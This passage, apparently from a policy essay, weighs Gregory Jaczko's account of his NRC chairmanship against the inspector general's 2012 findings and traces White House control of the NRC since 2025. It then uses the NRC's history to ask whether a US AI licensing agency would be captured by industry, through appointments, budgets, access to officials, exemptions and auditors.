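Reid said that Jaczko's critics were worried about the nuclear industry, while Jaczko was worried about the American people. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner from 1977 to 1982, said that strong disagreements among commissioners were normal and that he did not believe Jaczko was "raging around the agency". He was also unimpressed that members of both parties had signed the letter. He argued that Washington has a "nuclear party" that includes both Democrats and Republicans, and that all four signers belonged to it while Jaczko never had.

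Magwood's case offers some evidence for Bradford's view. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2009), a watchdog group, had urged Obama to reconsider nominating Magwood because he had spent his entire career working for and promoting the nuclear industry. But a commissioner who favors the industry can still tell the truth about a chairman who yells at people. Bradford's argument explains why the four might have wanted Jaczko gone, but it doesn't explain the career staff's accounts, which Bell collected in his second investigation.

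### The inspector general's report of June 2012

Accounts of Bell's second report again varied by source. Associated Press (2012) reported that he had concluded Jaczko "engaged in bullying and intimidation". Dalton (2012), *Jaczko Did Not Exceed Authority On Fukushima Accident, Report Concludes*, led with Bell's rejection of a charge. A pronuclear blog post, Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, summarized one finding as "Jaczko lied to Congress".

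Bell's own summary, in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012), is more mixed than any of these:

| Allegation against Jaczko | What Bell found |
|---|---|
| He exceeded his authority after Fukushima and kept colleagues uninformed | Not substantiated. His ordinary powers covered his actions, and he made reasonable efforts to inform the others. He would not say clearly whether he was using emergency powers. |
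| He broke procedure by having the staff withdraw a paper on Fukushima | No violation. But he had the top managers' views cut from the paper, and the commissioners expected to receive them. |
| He controlled what information reached the commission | He did so at times. The law does not make clear how far a chairman may go. |
| He told the commission's secretary not to follow the majority | He did at first. The agency's rules conflicted on whether the secretary answered to him or to the commission. |
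| His behavior created a chilled workplace | Bell identified more than 15 examples of behavior that discouraged open discussion. Some senior officials avoided him. |
| He gave Congress inaccurate testimony | His testimony conflicted in five areas with what senior NRC officials told Bell. |

The Associated Press slightly overstated the bullying finding. Bell wrote that executives and commissioners gave specific examples of what they "perceived" as bullying, meant to make them side with Jaczko against their own judgment. The blog's charge of lying goes much further than Bell's findings. He reported that witnesses' accounts conflicted, but did not find that Jaczko had meant to deceive anyone.

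The finding about information most weakens the book's argument. Jaczko complains that commissioners friendly to the industry bypassed the chairman to influence the staff's work. Bell found that Jaczko himself had made a senior official change the staff's recommendation in one paper, removed managers' opinions from another, and at first told the staff to stop preparing a third. Two former chairmen said they had never changed the staff's views in such papers and had expressed any disagreement in their votes. Jaczko did have an arguable legal case, because a House committee had described the chairman as responsible for guiding and developing staff proposals, though Carter said that his 1980 plan did not let a chairman interfere with them.

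In the Fukushima case, the commissioners eventually saw the advice that Jaczko had removed, and it informed their votes. The harm to the agency's internal communication may have lasted longer. Nobody told Bell that they would hesitate to bring Jaczko a safety concern, but some officials might have told Jaczko less about other matters. A chairman who suspects his staff of giving in to the industry needs to hear their real opinions, if only to find out whether he is right.

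In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko on the Report*, Jaczko answered that there had been no wrongdoing and that the report contained "nothing new of substance". He noted that the NRC had ranked among the best places to work in the federal government throughout his chairmanship. That ranking covered the whole agency, where most employees would rarely have dealt with the chairman, while Bell's examples came from the commissioners and senior executives who did.

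### Why Jaczko resigned

Jaczko announced on May 21, 2012, that he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor. Atomic Insights attributes his departure to Bell's findings, but the second report became public five weeks after the announcement. The White House may have known the findings in advance, and it had known about the commissioners' complaints since the previous October.

The book gives a different reason, which von Hippel accepts. Republicans planned to give Svinicki, who supported the Yucca project, another five-year term. Reid wanted a Yucca critic on the commission for just as long, so he pushed Jaczko out and chose Allison Macfarlane, a geologist, to replace him. Von Hippel calls Reid the Senate minority leader at the time, but Reid was majority leader until January 2015. That makes the book's account more plausible, because the majority leader largely decides which nominees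 get a vote.

World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* also hints at such a bargain. It quotes James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the committee that oversaw the NRC, looking forward to votes on Macfarlane and Svinicki together. Both explanations could be true. Reid had defended Jaczko in December 2011, but a chairman whose colleagues had all turned against him would have been easier for Reid to give up.

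If Jaczko's account is right, he was removed by his own patron to protect a policy on nuclear waste, not by the industry for pursuing safety reforms after Fukushima. His replacement, Macfarlane, went on to support filtered vents, so the industry did not get a more compliant chairman.

Von Hippel values the book's account of how the NRC works but was disappointed that it does not discuss the outcomes of the important post-Fukushima decisions. Neither he nor *Publishers Weekly*, which disliked the book's tone, checks Jaczko's version of his own conduct against Bell's interviews. Readers can check Jaczko's claims about fire rules and safety votes against public records, so those claims deserve more trust than his account of his own quarrels.

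### White House control since 2025

Reid's influence over the NRC depended on getting one sympathetic person made chairman. Since 2025, President Trump has gone further by using powers over the whole commission.

Congress had already changed the agency's goals. In 2012 the NRC described its mission as protecting public health and safety, the environment and national security. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to prepare the country for new kinds of reactor, required the NRC to add efficiency to that mission. According to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the new mission statement keeps the NRC a safety regulator that does not promote nuclear power, but puts more emphasis on speed so that companies can deploy new technology on time. This is still quite different from the double role of promoter and regulator that Congress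 abolished in 1974. But a staff member who wants more time to examine a design now has to weigh the delay against the efficiency goal in the agency's mission.

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their rules to the White House's regulatory review office. In a Columbia University discussion, published as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, one participant explained that a rule used to be final once the commission adopted it, but now the White House can ask for changes. If a majority of commissioners refuses, the NRC's chairman may have to take the dispute to the head of the review office. That puts the chairman in an awkward position, since the president chooses who holds the job.

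A second order, on May 23, 2025, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In mid-June Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, though the order had not called for the removal of any commissioner. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays*. The law lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. As Morgan Lewis notes, Hanson did not contest the removal, so no court decided whether it was legal.

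Even early resignations used to be rare. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* counts only three between 1977 and 2010. Hanson's dismissal threatens the commission's independence more than a resignation would, because every remaining commissioner now knows they could be fired for a vote.

Former NRC officials, including former chairman Stephen Burns, protested in a letter that the firing could put politics ahead of public safety. Reuters' Gardner reported the letter and the White House's reply that Trump was modernizing nuclear regulation "while prioritizing safety and resilience". The Washington Examiner reported that the industry also criticized the firing. Companies have a reason to want a credible regulator. When Bell's second report came out in 2012, the head of NEI said that confidence in nuclear energy depended as much on the NRC's credibility as on plant safety.

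By early 2026 Trump had also named a new chairman, Ho Nieh, and moved some of the NRC's authority to DOE. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, wrote that the agency could no longer set safety standards without White House interference. *Pallone Issues Warning*, from the Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Hanson's firing illegal and accused the White House, DOE and staff linked to DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, of attacking the NRC's independence.

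Nieh rejected the charge in April, telling House lawmakers that the administration was not attacking his agency (Portuondo, 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). Democrats at the hearing pointed to staff cuts and to new ways of licensing reactors. *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the NRC's proposed budget for 2027 as $892.3 million. The agency requested $1.038 billion for fiscal year 2012, before fifteen years of inflation. The NRC is therefore trying to rewrite its rules and license unfamiliar reactors with considerably less money than Jaczko had. Nieh's assurance is hard to evaluate, because a chairman whom the president can replace would have difficulty saying anything else. If the commission refused a White House request to change a rule, that would be better evidence.

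The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, thinks the critics overlook how poorly the commission performed when presidents left it alone. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* calculates that since 2019 commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their procedures allow 18 to 60 days, and have finished only 20 percent of votes on time. No administration had tried to remove commissioners for neglecting their duties. The article also cites the 2011 letter about Jaczko as a warning sign from inside the agency.

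These figures are a good reason to enforce deadlines, and the drawn-out Yucca vote is another. They don't justify firing Hanson, because they cover the whole commission and don't show that he was slower than his colleagues. A president could also use the power to remove slow commissioners to get rid of careful ones. If future presidents give reasons for each removal and courts review them, the power might make the NRC more accountable without making it obedient to the president.

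AI companies' demand for electricity has added to the pressure for faster licensing. Trump's May 2025 order lists AI among the industries that new reactors could supply, and Google and Amazon have made deals with companies that plan to build them. Technology companies that don't hold a nuclear license therefore have a stake in how quickly the NRC grants licenses to others. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that interest would amount to capture only if the companies had sought the changes at the NRC and helped bring them about.

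## Would an AI licensing agency be captured?

### What exists and what politicians have proposed

No US law requires a company to get a license before it develops or releases an AI model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for such a law in May 2023. Congress did not create the agency he proposed, which would have licensed systems above a certain level of capability and could have revoked the license of a company that broke its safety standards.

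President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary program in which AI companies share new models with federal evaluators. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Yet within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a few US companies. The article called this licensing in all but name and objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

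Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), labs would then need the agency's permission to work on "advanced" AI, and the agency's secretary would decide what counts as advanced. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill, and Trump could veto it. Congress has enacted neither this bill nor an earlier Senate proposal to have the Department of Energy test AI systems (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

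*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) explicitly uses the NRC as a reference point. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, wants a commission of about five members with power to investigate companies, write rules and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should grant licenses.

For now, the main federal arrangement is an accord that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them and have a committee of its board review the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and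 to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable models, but none of these laws requires companies to get permission in advance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

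### Three lessons from the NRC's history

Jaczko's memoir seems to have played little part in this debate, which draws on the NRC's history instead. Some researchers treat nuclear regulation as a template. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the review concerns weapons, rivalry between states and international agreements, but Hatz calls one group of works, on domestic safety regulation, "quite optimistic". Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, for example, want AI developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance, as nuclear regulators require. Other writers in the group want a single oversight body with its own deep technical expertise.

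Hatz's review included only works that made recommendations for governing AI, which may have left out people who think nuclear regulation shows what to avoid. The review doesn't discuss regulatory capture, a serious omission for anyone who wants to copy the NRC, because the agency had all the legal power it needed to enforce its 1980 fire rules and still spent decades granting exemptions and extensions.

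Other people think the NRC was too strict. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), blamed excessive precaution for holding back civilian nuclear power, and considered this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. He argued that slowing AI would also lead to deaths. On this view, when a regulator blocks a reactor, people burn more coal, and the deaths from air pollution never appear in the regulator's accident statistics. Delaying an AI system that diagnoses cancer could likewise cause deaths that the regulator doesn't count.

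This is a good reason to consider the harm delay can cause, but the NRC was only one cause of nuclear power's decline. By the mid-1970s utilities were already canceling reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. A slow regulator can also be lenient. The NRC took years to review new reactors while it let the operators of old plants put off fire protection. An AI agency that behaved this way would benefit established companies, whose existing models would stay on sale while their competitors waited.

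Warnings about capture in AI policy rely more on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries than on nuclear power. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on US policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches policymakers. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Their answers suggest where to look for capture, but they aren't evidence that a particular policy changed because a company wanted it to, which Carpenter and Moss would require.

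### Appointments and budgets

Jaczko argues that the nuclear industry screens the NRC's commissioners through the Senate. AI companies would have the same motive and an advantage that utilities lack. Many of the people who understand the newest AI systems work for the companies that build them, or did until recently, so many of a president's qualified candidates for commissioner would come from those companies.

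The White House accord is an early example of how the industry can influence appointments. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. According to Stan, one vice chair of the task force that now handles it is Scott Kupor. He was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, which invests in AI companies. As with William Magwood at the NRC, we can't infer how an official will decide from a career in the industry.

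The Senate might matter less for an AI agency than it did for Jaczko. Sunstein writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. A president could therefore probably fire an AI commissioner at will, as Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the NRC. A company with the president's support wouldn't need to win over senators or a majority of the commission, but if it lost that support, it might be refused a license for reasons unrelated to safety.

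An AI agency would also face the kind of budget pressure the NRC did. Sunstein suggests that AI companies might pay for the agency, but this wouldn't protect it from a senator like Pete Domenici. When Domenici threatened the NRC's budget, the commission was already recovering nearly all its costs from the companies it licensed, but it could still spend only what Congress approved. Industry fees would make an AI agency more independent only if the law also took away Congress's power to cut its spending each year, and many legislators would be reluctant to give up that control.

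A budget cut might hurt an AI agency sooner than it hurt the NRC. The agency would have to compete with AI companies for specialists and buy enough computing power to test their models. The technology industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, while the NRC's proposed 2027 budget is less than $1 billion.

### Access to officials

Reactor designs change slowly, and many engineers outside the utilities understand them, including those in universities, national laboratories and the navy. An AI regulator would have fewer outside experts to consult. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Most of what they do know about a model still in development stays inside the company developing it. According to Wilkins, the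 Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department complete access to labs' computer systems and data centers. That access would help overcome the labs' secrecy, but the department would still need people able to interpret what they found.

So far, the public record doesn't show companies overwhelming officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control regulators through information.

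But the study measured what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on the final text of other federal rules. The study also couldn't observe private meetings, the access Jaczko complained about. To test his claim for AI, researchers would need officials' calendars and successive drafts of a rule.

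AI companies are less united than nuclear utilities. Many utilities are regional monopolies that don't compete for each other's customers, and they lobby together through the Nuclear Energy Institute. The leading AI companies compete intensely. If one claimed that a safety test was technically impossible, a regulator could ask another whether it already ran the test. This wouldn't work where the companies' interests coincide, such as in limiting their liability for accidents.

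### Exemptions

The NRC granted more than 900 exemptions from its fire rules, largely because it had imposed the rules on existing buildings. AI companies can change their products much more easily, so the pressure for exemptions would come from the speed of those changes. Ball notes that companies update their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, almost every week. If every update needed a new license, the agency couldn't keep up, so it would have to decide which changes were too small to review. Companies would then have a reason to describe important changes as minor.

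The agency might also have a more powerful way to excuse companies than formal exemptions. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the secretary could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology improved. Some flexibility is necessary, because a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models made by small firms. But raising the threshold could release a whole class of models from regulation. The agency could make this harder to abuse by publishing each decision and the evidence for it, whereas the NRC lacked even a central record of its fire exemptions.

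An AI licensing agency would also be tempted to use enforcement discretion. Once millions of people and businesses rely on a model, withdrawing it harms them as well as the company. An agency that found a breach might give the company a few more months to fix it, then a few more, as the NRC did with plants preparing to adopt the voluntary fire standard.

### Costs and benefits without an accident record

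Sunstein suggests that an AI commission might generally have to consider costs and benefits when it writes rules. The NRC's decision on filtered vents depended heavily on the assumed damage from an accident. For AI, the probability of an accident would be at least as hard to estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. If the accident has a 1 in 100 chance each year, the safeguard is worth $10 billion a year, or 100 times its cost. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, it is worth $1 million a year, a hundredth of its cost.

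Experience couldn't settle which figure is right. If the annual risk stayed constant, five years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 45 percent a year. Thirty such years would still allow for a risk of almost 10 percent a year. The NRC also has few meltdowns to learn from, but it can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts with long records. An AI model has no comparable parts, and records of an old model may be of little use in judging a new one.

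The result would therefore depend on who chose the probability and who had to prove the case. The companies would hold much of the relevant evidence. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that the risk is low enough, though the developers' calculations would rest on uncertain assumptions too. A bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted for lawmakers would put more of the burden on the government. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would limit official action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. An agency that couldn't estimate a danger would also have trouble proving it was imminent.

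### Licensing as a barrier to entry

Jaczko complains about weak rules, but an AI licensing agency could also be captured through strict ones, which established companies may favor because they keep competitors out. After Sam Altman testified in 2023, some critics suspected OpenAI of wanting this, although he had said that the rules should fall mainly on the leading companies. A $50 million safety review would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin a startup with $20 million.

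The leading companies' more recent actions don't fit this suspicion very well. They signed a voluntary accord, and Anthropic's reported draft would restrict the government's power to stop a model. Companies that wanted a strict licensing law to protect them from competition would have good reason to ask the next Congress for one. Until they do, lax capture looks like the more immediate danger, and it was also the main worry of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

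In any case, a licensing requirement would only partly protect American incumbents from competition. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) points out that anyone with an internet connection can already download capable open-source models. A US license to develop AI would not stop foreign developers from releasing more of them. To block that competition, the government would have to restrict which models people could use, and businesses that rely on cheap ones would object.

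### Proposed remedies

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government instead authorize and oversee several competing private regulators, which would certify AI developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. With several regulators, capturing one would matter less, and each could try different standards.

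Companies could take their business to whichever private body was easiest to satisfy. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on government oversight of those bodies, and the industry could try to capture that oversight too. The NRC's voluntary fire standard is another discouraging precedent. Operators that turned it down cited cost, and an AI company that didn't fear lawsuits would likewise have little reason to join Ball's scheme.

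The outside auditors in the White House accord have a simpler conflict of interest, because the companies they examine will hire them. Arthur Andersen audited Enron under a similar arrangement and approved its accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. The AI companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum internal standards. If those standards are weak, an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them. A public body could fix much of this by writing common standards, assigning the auditors and billing the companies.

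Supervision modeled on bank examination would give officials continuous, confidential access to the labs and let them demand changes before a problem became a crisis. Koonin sees merit in this but doubts that the government would have enough leverage. Banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or release its model openly. Moving would be harder than Koonin implies, because the lab would still want American customers and data centers. But unlike a utility with a reactor in Georgia, a lab can threaten to leave, and even an implausible threat might make officials more accommodating.

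Close supervision can also lead to cultural capture. Examiners who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to see risk as the engineers do, and confidentiality would keep outsiders from noticing. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants full time and limits how long they can stay at one site. An AI agency could set similar limits, but with so few leading labs, it would soon run out of new places to send its examiners.

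*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would reduce the pressure for exemptions, since a company couldn't escape the rules by calling a new model an update. It would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. And if the rules applied only to big developers, those developers couldn't easily use them to keep startups out. But a small company might build something dangerous before it was large enough to be covered. The agency would also deal with the same few companies year after year, and its staff could grow as close to them as Jaczko thought the NRC's staff were to the utilities.

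### Influence without an agency

Every remedy for capture may have a weakness, but having no agency wouldn't end AI companies' influence over the rules. Under the accord, they decide how strict their controls will be and which auditor will check them, and the only penalty for breaking a "morally binding" promise is embarrassment. They can therefore get lenient rules without capturing a regulator. Having no agency would avoid some real harms, though, because a captured agency can keep out competitors and reassure the public with licenses that mean little.

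Without an agency, courts and legislatures could still act after something went wrong. Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is supposed to react to what the public wants. The NRC was often reactive too, and it was slow. Its fire rules came five years after the Browns Ferry fire, and compliance was still uncertain decades later. But without the NRC, no inspectors would have discovered in 2000 that plants were relying on unapproved measures.

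Moss and Carpenter's distinction between weak and strong capture is a better test than whether the industry has influence. The NRC required maintenance programs in 1991 over the industry's objections, and it required stronger vents after Fukushima, though it later refused to require filters. By contrast, operators of fewer than half of the country's reactors had opted for the voluntary fire standard by 2012. An AI agency weakened by the industry could still be worth having if it prevented more harm than its delays and barriers caused.

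The government has decided which models people can use even without a licensing agency. When it restricted Fable and GPT 5.6 in June 2026, companies had no published standard to meet, which gave them a strong incentive to seek favors in private. A licensing agency that had to publish its rules and explain its decisions would at least leave a record that outsiders could check for capture.
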